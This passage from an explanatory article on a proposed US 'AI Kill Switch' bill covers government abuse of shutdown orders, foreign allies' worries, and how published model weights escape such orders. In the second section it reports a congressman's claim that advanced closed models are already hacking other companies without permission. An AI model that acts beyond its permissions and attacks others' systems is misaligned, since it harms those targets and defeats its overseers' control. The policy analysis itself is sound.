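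Governments could also abuse the power. The American bill requires a report to Congress on every order but sets no deadline for it, and exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom of information laws. Officials could therefore shut down a model and tell the public very little. Foreign customers worry about a US "kill switch", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats in July to push back on such talk, according to a Reuters report cited by Politico. Published triggers and time limits would give allies some assurance, but a British hospital using an American model would still depend on the US government's decision.

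### Copies beyond recall

A shutdown order is no use once a model's weights are published. The American bill would not cover a developer that only published weights, because it applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. Marlin concludes that the bill "controls providers, not crime", since criminals can run open or foreign models.

Lieu answers that the most advanced closed models are already hacking other companies without permission, an argument he made on 6 August when he urged Congress to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He is right that a power over closed models is worth having while they remain ahead, but their lead in hacking may last only a few months. After that, governments and companies have to rely on fixing the systems attackers might target. Microsoft now recommends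 that businesses apply security patches within three days, instead of the traditional two to four weeks.
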